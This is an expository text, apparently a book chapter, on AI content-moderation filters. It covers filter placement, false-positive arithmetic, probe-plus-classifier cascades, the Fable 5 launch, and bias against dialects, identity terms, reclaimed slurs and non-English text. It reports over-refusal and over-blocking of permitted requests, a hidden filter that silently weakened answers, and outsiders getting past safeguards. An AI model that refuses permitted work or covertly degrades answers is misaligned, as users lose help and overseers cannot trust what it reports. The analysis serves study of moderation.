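A filter that checks only requests has to act before the model answers. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, measured the drawbacks of this. The researchers, from Microsoft and the startup Goodfire, used 1,250 English prompts that trained annotators had written about sex, hate, violence and self-harm. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each prompt, and people labelled both prompt and answer for harm. The researchers then worked out what users would have seen with Microsoft's commercial filter in different positions.

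An outcome counted as useful if the user saw a harmless, relevant response. A refusal could count if it addressed what the user had asked.

| Position of the filter | Useful responses | Harmful responses shown | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Requests only | 47.8% | 1.3% | 49.8% |
| Responses only | 85.7% | 2.4% | 9.6% |
| Requests and responses | 45.8% | 1.0% | 52.1% |
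| Responses only, with rewriting | 95.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

Only 41 of the 622 prompts that the request filter blocked were safe, so most of the apparent large loss of usefulness came from blocking unsafe prompts. The annotators had written many harmful prompts on purpose. In most of these unsafe cases, the model would have refused or answered harmlessly without the filter, which replaced that response with a standard notice. The filters differed much less on safe prompts, where the request filter blocked 41, the response filter blocked 26, and the two together blocked 65.

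The response filter was not very accurate either. Without a filter, the models gave 46 harmful responses. The filter flagged 120 responses, but only 16 of them were harmful, for a precision of 13 percent and a recall of 35 percent. The product still did fairly well because the models rarely wrote anything harmful.

Hu and colleagues draw no universal rule from this, but suggest that a company first decide how many harmful responses it can accept and then choose the most useful arrangement within that limit. On their prompts, a company that could accept 2.4 percent would filter only responses, while one that could accept only 1 percent would have to filter prompts too. The arrangements ranked in the same order on 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public dataset, with a different filter and with AI models as graders.

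On ordinary traffic, the choice between filtering both requests and responses and filtering only responses affects few people. The researchers compared the two by replaying 150,454 requests from two days of real use. Dropping the request filter reduced the number of blocks from about 224 to 172 and added about two harmful responses. An automatic grader judged which responses were harmful, because privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the conversations.

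A response filter delays the text. It can also act too late when the model is working as an agent, because the model may have sent an email or deleted a file before there is any response to check.

### Rewriting a flagged response

The last row of the table describes a product that tries to replace a flagged response before resorting to a block. When the filter flags a response, a small classifier selects either a rewritten answer or a refusal with an explanation, depending on the request. A language model with 4 billion parameters writes the new response, and the same filter checks it. If the filter flags the new response too, the product blocks it.

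Of the 120 flagged responses, 117 passed on the second attempt, and human reviewers judged all 117 safe and relevant. Choosing the type of reply and writing it took about half a second on average. Rewriting can fix the filter's false positives but not harmful responses the filter never flags, so the same 30 still reached users.

"Relevant" is also an easy standard to meet. When Hu and colleagues looked closely at 109 cases, they found that rewritten answers averaged 248 words, down from 382, and often replaced specific terms with general ones. Some rewritten answers on subjects close to self-harm omitted the crisis line information in the original. The measure of usefulness did not capture this loss, though the phone number may have been the most valuable part of the answer for a person in distress.

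### Ten thousand false alarms

A filter on ordinary traffic also rarely has anything harmful to detect. In Hu and colleagues' replay, only about 0.08 percent of the responses shown were harmful, according to the automatic labels.

At the rate Markov and colleagues found for self-harm in 2022, 400 of every million requests are undesired. A filter with 90 percent recall catches 360 of them and misses 40. If it also flags 1 percent of the 999,600 acceptable requests, it produces 9,996 false positives.

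| False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 360 | 9,996 | 3.5% |
| 0.05% | 360 | about 500 | 42% |

In the first row, a human reviewer would read 29 flagged requests to find one that was correctly flagged. A company that suspended accounts on this evidence would mostly punish innocent people. Even in the second row, more than half of the flags are wrong.

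The company cannot move a filter from the first row to the second by changing the threshold, because recall would fall. To keep recall at 90 percent, the company needs a filter that separates the two kinds of request better. Such a filter is usually a larger model, and it would have to run on all one million requests. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained from a written policy, increased computation by 23.7 percent.

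### A cheap screen and a second check

Anthropic's solution was to run the compute-heavy filter on only a small part of the traffic. Hoagy Cunningham, Jerry Wei, Sharma and colleagues described the new system, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. The first of its two stages uses very little computation to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation, but the user never notices it.

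The first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the chat model's own internal activity. As the model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it would otherwise discard. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z*<sub>*t*</sub> = *w* · *a*<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*, with σ(*z*<sub>*t*</sub>) as the estimated probability of harm

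Here *a*<sub>*t*</sub> contains the activations at token *t* from all of the model's layers, and σ is the same function that turns scores into probabilities in a reward model. The chat model has already processed the text, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a mid-sized open model, Sharma and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

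A probe that acted on single tokens would be too sensitive to isolated high scores, so in training the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens. Suppose one token scores 8 and the fifteen around it score −2. The score of 8 alone corresponds to a probability of harm above 99.9 percent, but the average is about −1.4, which corresponds to about 20 percent.

Training has a further difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange while the probe has to judge it token by token. A harmful conversation may begin in exactly the same way as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50 percent for that shared beginning, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers therefore weighted each position by its average score *z̄*<sub>*t*</sub>:

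weight<sub>*t*</sub> = exp(*z̄*<sub>*t*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*z̄*<sub>*k*</sub>)

If three positions score −3, −3 and 2, the third receives about 99 percent of the weight. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with little penalty, but a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation brings a large one.

In the second stage, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reads the request and response together. Sharma and colleagues found this more reliable than judging a response alone, since its meaning can depend on the question. The final score combines both stages:

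*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 · *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 · *z*<sub>classifier</sub>

A probe score of 1 and a classifier score of −3 combine to give −0.8, or a probability of 31 percent, so the second stage can reverse the first stage's result. The combination works partly because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Their scores agreed less than those of two separate classifiers did. Used alone, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, which would be a serious fault in a filter that blocked people directly.

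During a month of live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage. At that rate, it would send 55,000 of the batch's million requests. If those include 380 of the 400 undesired requests and the second stage catches 95 percent of them, the whole system catches 361. To keep false positives near 500, the second stage can wrongly flag about 1 in 110 of the acceptable requests it sees. An error rate of about 1 percent would be far too high on all traffic, but it is low enough here. It is also harder to achieve here, because the probe has already cleared the easy cases.

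### How much better is the new system?

According to Anthropic, the first generation of the filter added 0.38 percentage points to refusals of harmless queries, and the new generation refuses 0.05 percent of them, a drop of 87 percent. The added computation fell from 23.7 percent to about 1 percent. Sharma and colleagues also give figures for a rebuilt version of the first design and for two intermediate designs. These figures make the improvement in refusals look smaller.

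| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and response together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system refused about a third fewer queries than the rebuilt version, but more than either intermediate system. The older figure of 0.38 came from a different version and a fairly small sample. The clearest gain is in cost. The vulnerability rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, and the systems protected different Claude models, so small differences between the rates mean little. Determined users still sometimes get past both the filters and the model's own training.

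The 0.05 percent also includes every query the system would have refused, even any it was right to refuse. These filters cover only weapons of mass destruction, which most users never ask about. Many more people encountered Anthropic's filters when the company extended them to wider subjects in June 2026.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer filters, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic had earlier kept models of this class from the public because they were good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

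Fable 5's filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but that average included many people who only wrote code or business documents. The biology filter was deliberately crude, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later acknowledged that Anthropic had launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked".

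Anthropic gave several reasons for accepting so many false positives. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could substantially help a malicious person develop a biological weapon. Dangerous and beneficial research can also look alike. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Refining the filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the majority who never ask about biology. The company therefore built in a "safety margin", meaning that the filter blocks requests that are probably harmless.

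The reasoning comes down to a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the probability that a request is malicious, *H* the harm from answering a malicious request, and *C* the cost of blocking an innocent one. Blocking is the better choice if

*p* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If *H* is a million times *C*, the filter should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being malicious. Falling back to a weaker answer lowers this threshold further, because a weaker answer is better for the user than no answer, which makes *C* smaller.

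*H* is the weak point, because nobody outside the company can easily check it. It should include only the harm this model adds beyond what a search engine or another model would make possible. Blocking the model's answer prevents very little harm if a weaker model gives the same one.

### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also had a filter that detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. It made Claude's answers to these requests less effective without telling the user. According to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card (its safety documentation) described the filter. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 percent of requests.

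People who disagree about much else began criticizing the practice within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that such "secret sabotage" supported the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's, so the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, pointed out that the restriction could also affect people who develop AI for research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

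Anthropic apologised by the next day and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as with biology requests. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible filter takes time to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. A hidden filter can be narrower, and Anthropic had expected it to produce very few false positives. The company kept the restriction, telling Fortune (2026) that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to erode the American lead in chips and the software that runs them.

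Telling users when a filter has acted involves a trade-off. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined these filters, so some people who gained a notice probably also lost some answers. But if filters act secretly, outsiders can't confirm that the false positive rate is low. A visible block wastes a researcher's time without misleading them, whereas a researcher who unknowingly receives a deliberately weakened answer has no reason to report a mistake and may draw a wrong conclusion about the experiment instead of suspecting the model.

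The notice does not cover the limits that Anthropic later trained into Fable 5.2, because filters do not send notices about skills the model lacks.

### Suspension, return and a narrower filter

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, after the government lifted the controls.

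The model returned with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find. This gives some reason to doubt that the filter was a good exchange for users, because *H* in the comparison above was small for this behaviour, while programmers had more of their harmless requests flagged. But the government had shown that it could take the whole model away, which would have been much worse for the same programmers.

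In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. Staff rewrote the policy behind it, describing acceptable uses in much more detail, consulted outside experts and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork now usually reach Fable, and doctors and nurses get more help with clinical tasks. Anthropic said in its announcement that the new filter still generally caught dangerous material, but gave no figure for recall.

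Professional biologists gained much less. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to another model, now Opus 5, and Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development. It plans to offer these users verified access, which a later section covers.

Some users also pay for the filter's mistakes. If the filter stops a request before Claude has written anything, Anthropic charges for the request when the subject is biology, distillation or AI development, but not when it is cybersecurity. The company says that charging discourages coordinated attacks and that its false positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges. A researcher whose harmless question is wrongly blocked in one of those categories pays for a request Fable never answered, and pays separately for the Opus answer.

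### What happened to the test scores

Independent testers encountered Fable 5's filters as soon as the model was released. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how several of them dealt with the filters. Vals AI, a testing company, calculated one set of scores with Opus 4.8 answering the questions that the filters had stopped, and another with those questions counted as failures.

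| Test | With Opus answers | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, an overall measure | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score barely changed, but on the science questions Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 must have supplied the right answer to more than a third of them. A typical business user barely noticed the filters, but they made Fable 5 nearly unusable for some scientists unless those scientists accepted the older model's answers.

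A benchmark score doesn't measure Fable 5's own ability if it includes another model's work or counts blocked answers as wrong. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, the filters interrupted about 35 percent of the tasks, sometimes partway through, and Opus took over. The combined score was 22.0 percent, behind GPT-5.5's 24.0. On the tasks that Fable 5 did without interruption, it passed 22.8 percent, close to GPT-5.5's score. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic's 30-day storage rule would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

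Critics can fairly object that the headline abilities differ from the ones customers receive. The Batch adds that any score measured with the filters on can go out of date, since Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time. The August update adjusted them and probably changed the results on biology questions, though the model stayed the same.

Most of these people still got a good answer from the fallback model. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's best public model until Fable 5 appeared, so apart from the interruption, a biologist whose request fell back to it was no worse off than the week before. But the biologist was worse off than colleagues in other fields who could use Fable 5, and that disadvantage grows with the gap between the two models.

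### When the filter holds up the model

According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available on September 1 but kept Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners. Fable 5.2 followed in November.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the explanation that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already delayed some launches.

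In June, Anthropic released a model early and relied on an overly broad filter until it could build a better one. In November, it decided to build the filter before releasing the new model. A likely reason is that more capable models have a wider range of dangerous abilities, so a crude filter has to block more harmless work. The pause avoids those false positives, but it also withholds the new model from people whose requests no filter would have flagged.

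### Refusals that no filter caused

A user who gets no answer may blame the filter when the model itself declined. Over-refusal is a model's tendency, learned in training, to turn down acceptable requests. Over-blocking is the same mistake made by a filter. The two problems need different fixes, but a test that only counts unanswered questions can't distinguish them.

A filtered system can refuse far more often than its underlying model. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports that the underlying model had "very low rates of over-refusal" on harmless prompts. Yet Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. The two results come from different prompts, but the model's training can hardly explain such a large difference, so the filters were responsible for almost all of the refusals.

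Hu and colleagues' results without a filter also suggest that recent models seldom refuse bluntly. On the prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, 2.3 percent of responses from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 were harmless but irrelevant, a category that includes generic refusals and answers that missed the point. For GPT-5 on ToxicChat, the figure was 2.9 percent. The rate of over-refusal could be higher than these figures, because a polite, well-explained refusal of an innocent request would still count as relevant.

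Training can still produce a habit of refusing. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, o3 refused a question about pyrotechnics once it was worded more bluntly. The reward models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained on harmlessness alone in 2026 would teach a chat model to refuse far too often.

Correcting a fault in a chat model usually means training it again, but a company can patch some faults sooner by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Anthropic did this when it found that Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. New instructions on Claude.ai largely solved the problem there, but businesses that build their own products on the model have to write their own instructions until Anthropic corrects the fault in training.

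## Whose speech do filters misjudge?

An early version of OpenAI's 2022 filter classified "black women." as hateful, with high confidence. Markov and colleagues trace such errors to the training data. The filter also flagged "all immigrants," probably because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained this phrase were undesired, such as a misspelt threat to kill all immigrants. The other 4 were acceptable, such as a warning that people who make such threats go to jail. A filter that flagged every use of the phrase would classify 81 percent of these examples correctly, but it would usually be wrong in ordinary conversation, where most people who mention immigrants are not threatening them.

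The researchers wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" to break the filter's association between the names of groups and hate. They filled the blank either with a real group, such as Latinos, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object, such as a black blanket, which made it harmless. The contrast trains the filter not to flag a sentence for the word "black" or "selfish" alone. In the comparison of training data described earlier, 69,000 such sentences raised the filter's AUPRC for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

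Markov and colleagues report that this reduced the bias "to some degree" and that the synthetic sentences have limitations of their own. For example, every sentence about people in the published template is hateful and the harmless ones are all about objects, so the template gives the filter no harmless sentence about Latinos to learn from. The AUPRC figure covers all hateful content together, so it doesn't show whether the remaining errors affect some groups more than others.

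### Names of groups

Researchers knew about this problem before OpenAI built its filter. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the earlier work. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that a group's name can become a false signal of toxicity when it appears disproportionately in abusive training examples. A filter with this fault may flag a plain statement such as "I'm gay". Dixon and colleagues proposed measuring the effect with synthetic test sentences.

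Later audits looked at fiction, which matters more now that people write stories with chat models. Mahomed and colleagues had GPT write 3,309 synopses for 100 popular American television shows, and OpenAI's filter flagged a substantial portion of them. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, audited five moderation services across nine identity groups. They used about 544,000 online comments and similar short texts, and about 24,000 longer texts, mostly plots of films and television episodes. They counted a plot as acceptable if the film or episode was rated PG-13 or milder, or the television equivalent.

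Their measure compares a group's false positive rate with the overall one:

suppression of group *i* = (false positive rate on texts about group *i*) / (false positive rate on all texts)

A value of 2 means the service wrongly flags acceptable texts about the group twice as often as acceptable texts in general. These are the worst-affected groups for the three systems that return a yes-or-no flag.

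| System | Comments and other short texts | Plots and other longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's filter | Non-Christian, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | White, 2.33 | Non-Christian, 2.35 |
| Claude with a moderation prompt | White, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |

The worst-affected group was not always a minority. Plots about men may have been wrongly flagged more often because they contain more fighting, and the services often flagged violence that the age ratings allow. Across the whole audit, texts about seven of the nine groups were more likely than other texts to be wrongly flagged. The exceptions were texts about straight people and Christians.

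The category of the wrong flags also varied with the subject of the text. Filters tended to wrongly flag texts about disability for self-harm or health, texts about sexual orientation for sexual content, and texts about non-Christian religions for violence or hate. A company that checked only its hate category for bias would therefore miss most of the wrong flags on texts about disability.

*A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) studied comedians who tried writing with language models. Many were frustrated that the models rejected requests for material from the perspective of someone with their identity. They blamed moderation, though they could not see whether a filter had stopped the request or the model had declined it. The chat model can also treat users unequally, which a later section covers.

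For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), the largest audit of commercial moderation services, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent over five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw between March and August 2024. They found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate. In one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385. Only half the texts were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did better overall, and OpenAI has since replaced the filter that was tested.

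### Dialects and a single threshold

Filters can also misjudge text because of its dialect. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that common hate-speech datasets linked features of African American English with toxicity, and that models trained on them learned the link. The models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect. Part of the bias came from the raters, whose backgrounds the next section covers. Also in 2019, Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on each of five tweet datasets and found racial bias in all five classifiers.

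In *Not Safe for All* (August 2026), Kim, Choi and Kim took 4,616 requests for an image generator, 2,400 of them harmless, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five varieties of English. One harmless request described a photograph of an unmade bed with an open laptop on it. NSFW-T, an open filter that flags anything scoring above 0.5, gave the standard version of this request 0.07 and the African American English version 0.69, so it flagged only the second.

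NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6 percent of the harmless requests in standard American English. The rate was 32.4 percent in African American English and 43.8 percent in Chicano English, which many Mexican Americans speak. Indian English had almost the same rate as standard American English, and Jamaican English had a lower one, at 8.0 percent. A dialect's distance from standard American English therefore does not by itself lead to more flags.

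To test whether unfamiliar spelling alone explained the filter's behavior, the researchers added random typing errors to the standard requests. They added errors until a separate language model's representation of each text's meaning had changed about as much as it had with the dialect. The errors did not have the same effect on the filter, which suggests that it was reacting to features of the dialects.

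OpenAI's current filter had the opposite problem. It wrongly flagged only 0.2 percent of the harmless requests in standard English, but it caught slightly fewer of the harmful ones when they were in dialect. It caught 30.0 percent in standard English, 26.9 percent in African American English and 25.4 percent in Jamaican English. The low rate even in standard English may partly reflect a mismatch between the test's 14 kinds of harm and OpenAI's categories.

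Kim and colleagues traced the problem in NSFW-T to a shortage of dialect text in its training data. When they retrained the filter on a dataset of the same size with equal shares of all six varieties, the gap disappeared. Few companies have that much labelled dialect text, so the researchers also trained on an unbalanced dataset, sampling equally from each variety at every training step. This equal sampling accounted for most of the improvement.

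The exact rates may not apply to real users, because a language model wrote the dialect versions. Real speakers vary their language with the occasion and might describe a photograph in fairly standard English. The researchers had another model translate every request back and found that its meaning and toxicity had hardly changed, so the comparison still isolates the effect of dialect well.

### Slurs that depend on who is speaking

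Some groups have reclaimed the slurs that others use against them, as a sign of pride or friendship. The same word can be an insult or a friendly greeting, depending on who says it. A filter that processes only one message usually cannot reliably determine who wrote it.

HateCheck, a test suite that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, shows the difficulty with pairs of sentences, such as "We fought hard for queer rights" and one that uses "queer" as an insult. Four models, two of them commercial services, correctly classified only about 18 to 40 percent of the harmless reclaimed slurs but almost all of the harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few friendly uses of slurs.

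Newer training data can have the same gap. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, combined ten public datasets to train a filter called SafePhi. One consists of 36,050 Reddit comments that contain slurs. The researchers labelled 98 percent of these comments unsafe, including those the original dataset had classed as non-derogatory or as harmless words spelled like a slur. A filter could match 98 percent of these labels by flagging every comment. On the combined data, SafePhi had an F1 score of 0.89, against 0.77 for OpenAI's filter and 0.74 for Llama Guard. Part of that lead could come from learning labels that a member of the targeted group would dispute.

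The correct labels are also hard to determine. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people to judge 300 posts that contained slurs against Black people, LGBTQ people or women. Each person belonged to the group that the slur targets, but they still disagreed widely. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.06 and 0.21 for the three slurs. The researchers also asked whether each post deserved a report if its author belonged to the group, and again if the author did not. For two of the three slurs, scores from Jigsaw's Perspective filter were closer to the answers that assumed the author was an outsider.

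In November 2026, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang) tested eight newer systems, four dedicated filters and four general-purpose models, on the same 300 posts. It measured how well each system's verdicts agreed with the majority view of the community members using Cohen's kappa, where 0 again means agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 over all posts. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system scored below zero, and the highest score was 0.04.

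The open filter WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. Its developers built it to judge requests to a chat model rather than social media posts, but a person could easily use the same words in a chat. OpenAI's filter often gave friendly uses raised scores for hate and harassment, but it gave many hostile uses of the slur against women hate scores close to zero.

Google's ShieldGemma scores text against a written policy. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The filter's average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, and F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Most of that gain came from lower scores overall rather than from better separation of the two uses, so the filter also became more likely to let real abuse through.

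### Abuse without a slur

A filter that relies on words can also miss hostile sentences that contain none of the usual hostile words. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested for both kinds of error on about 1,400 English texts from seven public datasets, about half of them harmful. Among the general-purpose models Hu used as moderators, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B flagged a person's statement that coming out to their parents was very hard but also freeing. OLMo 2 7B, another of these models, let through the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools".

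Across all the texts, Llama flagged 85 percent of the harmless ones and missed 8 percent of the harmful ones. OLMo flagged only 10 percent of the harmless ones but missed 54 percent of the harmful ones. An accuracy score would not distinguish between these two kinds of error. Hu also tested four dedicated filters on six of the datasets. On average, they gave fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent of the harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, so many of the texts it missed contain content it was not designed to detect.

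Hu doesn't break the errors down by group, so the two examples show that such mistakes happen but not how often they happen to gay or disabled people. Hartmann and colleagues do break their results down by group, and they found that most services missed an especially large share of hate against disabled people and that all five had trouble with indirect hate against LGBTQ people. On one dataset of mostly indirect hate, Perspective wrongly flagged just 1.2 percent of the acceptable texts but missed 75.4 percent of the hateful ones, so a company that checked only for wrongly blocked speech would have thought the filter excellent.

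Hu compares models with a simple cost formula. If π is the share of texts that are harmful, and a miss counts λ times as much as a false alarm, the average cost per text is

*R* = (1 − π) · (false alarm rate) + π · λ · (miss rate)

Suppose 5 percent of texts are harmful and both kinds of error count equally. OLMo then averages 0.12 errors per text, while Qwen2.5 32B, the most accurate model in the test, averages 0.18. OLMo has the lower error rate even though it misses over half of the harmful texts, because harmful texts are rare. The formula doesn't account for who is harmed by each error, and misses mostly hurt the people the abuse targets.

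### Languages other than English

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages with HateCheck and its multilingual version, whose sentences native speakers wrote or checked. For each language, they used 138 to 145 hateful sentences without slurs, swearing or open insults. They also used several hundred harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to reject it. These are the results for two of the strongest systems.

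| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

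The false positive rates are high because the harmless sentences are deliberately difficult and because the developers built both filters to judge requests to a chat model rather than hate speech in general. The comparison between languages is more informative. Qwen3Guard flagged the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi, but it also missed 77 percent of the hate in that language. Its low false positive rate probably means that it couldn't interpret much of the text, rather than that it treats Hindi speakers better.

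Small tests exaggerate differences between languages. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a filter had a true error rate of 10 percent in each of ten languages, a test with 100 sentences per language would still show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and the worst. The difference between English and Spanish in the table therefore means very little, but the gaps for Arabic and Hindi are much too large to be due to chance.

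Part of the unevenness comes from using one threshold for every language. An older toxicity classifier in the same test gave harmless sentences a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 54 percent of the hate in French and 25 percent in Portuguese, but wrongly flagged 42 percent of harmless sentences in French and 58 percent in Portuguese. A company could change the balance between these errors by setting a different threshold for each language.

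No threshold helps much if the filter gives hateful and harmless sentences similar scores. The researchers measured this as the probability that the filter scores a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Qwen3Guard 8B reached 0.84 in English, 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi. Native speakers judging the same sentences scored 0.99, 0.86 and 0.92 on a comparable measure.

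Using a larger model widened the gap between languages. From the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8B version, the average in the other nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81, but Arabic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 and Hindi stayed at 0.54. The Hindi text was in Latin letters, which is how many people type it, and the result could differ for Hindi in its own script.

Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds moderation systems, and their paper argues for judging behaviour rather than vocabulary. They didn't test such a system. The figures above come from public models and test sentences that others can check. Developers also acknowledge the problem. Singh and colleagues warn that NVIDIA's 12-language filter may block too much content about some communities while missing harm in less common dialects and languages, and that average scores can hide failures in a single language.

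### What an average rate means for one person

A false positive rate sounds small when it applies to one message, but people send many messages. If *f* is the false positive rate and a person sends *n* harmless messages, the chance of at least one wrong block is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a filter wrongly flags 0.5 percent of a person's messages, that person has a 22 percent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in 50 messages. At a rate of 2 percent, the chance is 64 percent.

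Both people can be using the same product with a reported average of 0.5 percent. Suppose that a tenth of users write in a dialect for which the rate is 2 percent, and that it is one third of a percent for everyone else. If everyone sends the same number of harmless messages, the average is

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.33% = 0.5%

Over 50 messages, the dialect speakers have a 64 percent chance of having at least one message wrongly blocked, compared with about 15 percent for the others. If the dialect speakers were only 1 percent of users, their higher risk would barely change the average for all users.

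The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is rarely true. A person who often writes about disability will reuse the same words, and a filter that misclassifies those words once is likely to do so again. Wrong blocks therefore tend to affect the same few people repeatedly. To notice this pattern, a company would have to measure false positives for each user or group, and it often doesn't know which group a user belongs to.

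### Why a filter cannot be equal in every way

A filter generally cannot have the same false positive rate, recall and precision for every group, because groups receive different amounts of abuse. Proebsting and colleagues, for example, think it likely that texts about a marginalised group include more hate speech.

Let π be the share of messages about a group that are undesired, *r* the filter's recall and *f* its false positive rate. Then

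precision = π*r* / ( π*r* + (1 − π)*f* )

If a filter has the same recall *r* and false positive rate *f* for two groups with different base rates π, its precision must differ between them. In this invented example, the filter has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate for both groups.

| | Messages about group A | Messages about group B |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Undesired | 200 | 20 |
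| Correct flags | 180 | 18 |
| Wrong flags | 98 | about 100 |
| Precision | 65% | 15% |

The filter blocks the same share of harmless messages about group A as about group B, and it catches the same share of abuse against each. Yet most of the messages it blocks about group A are abusive, while most of those it blocks about group B are harmless.

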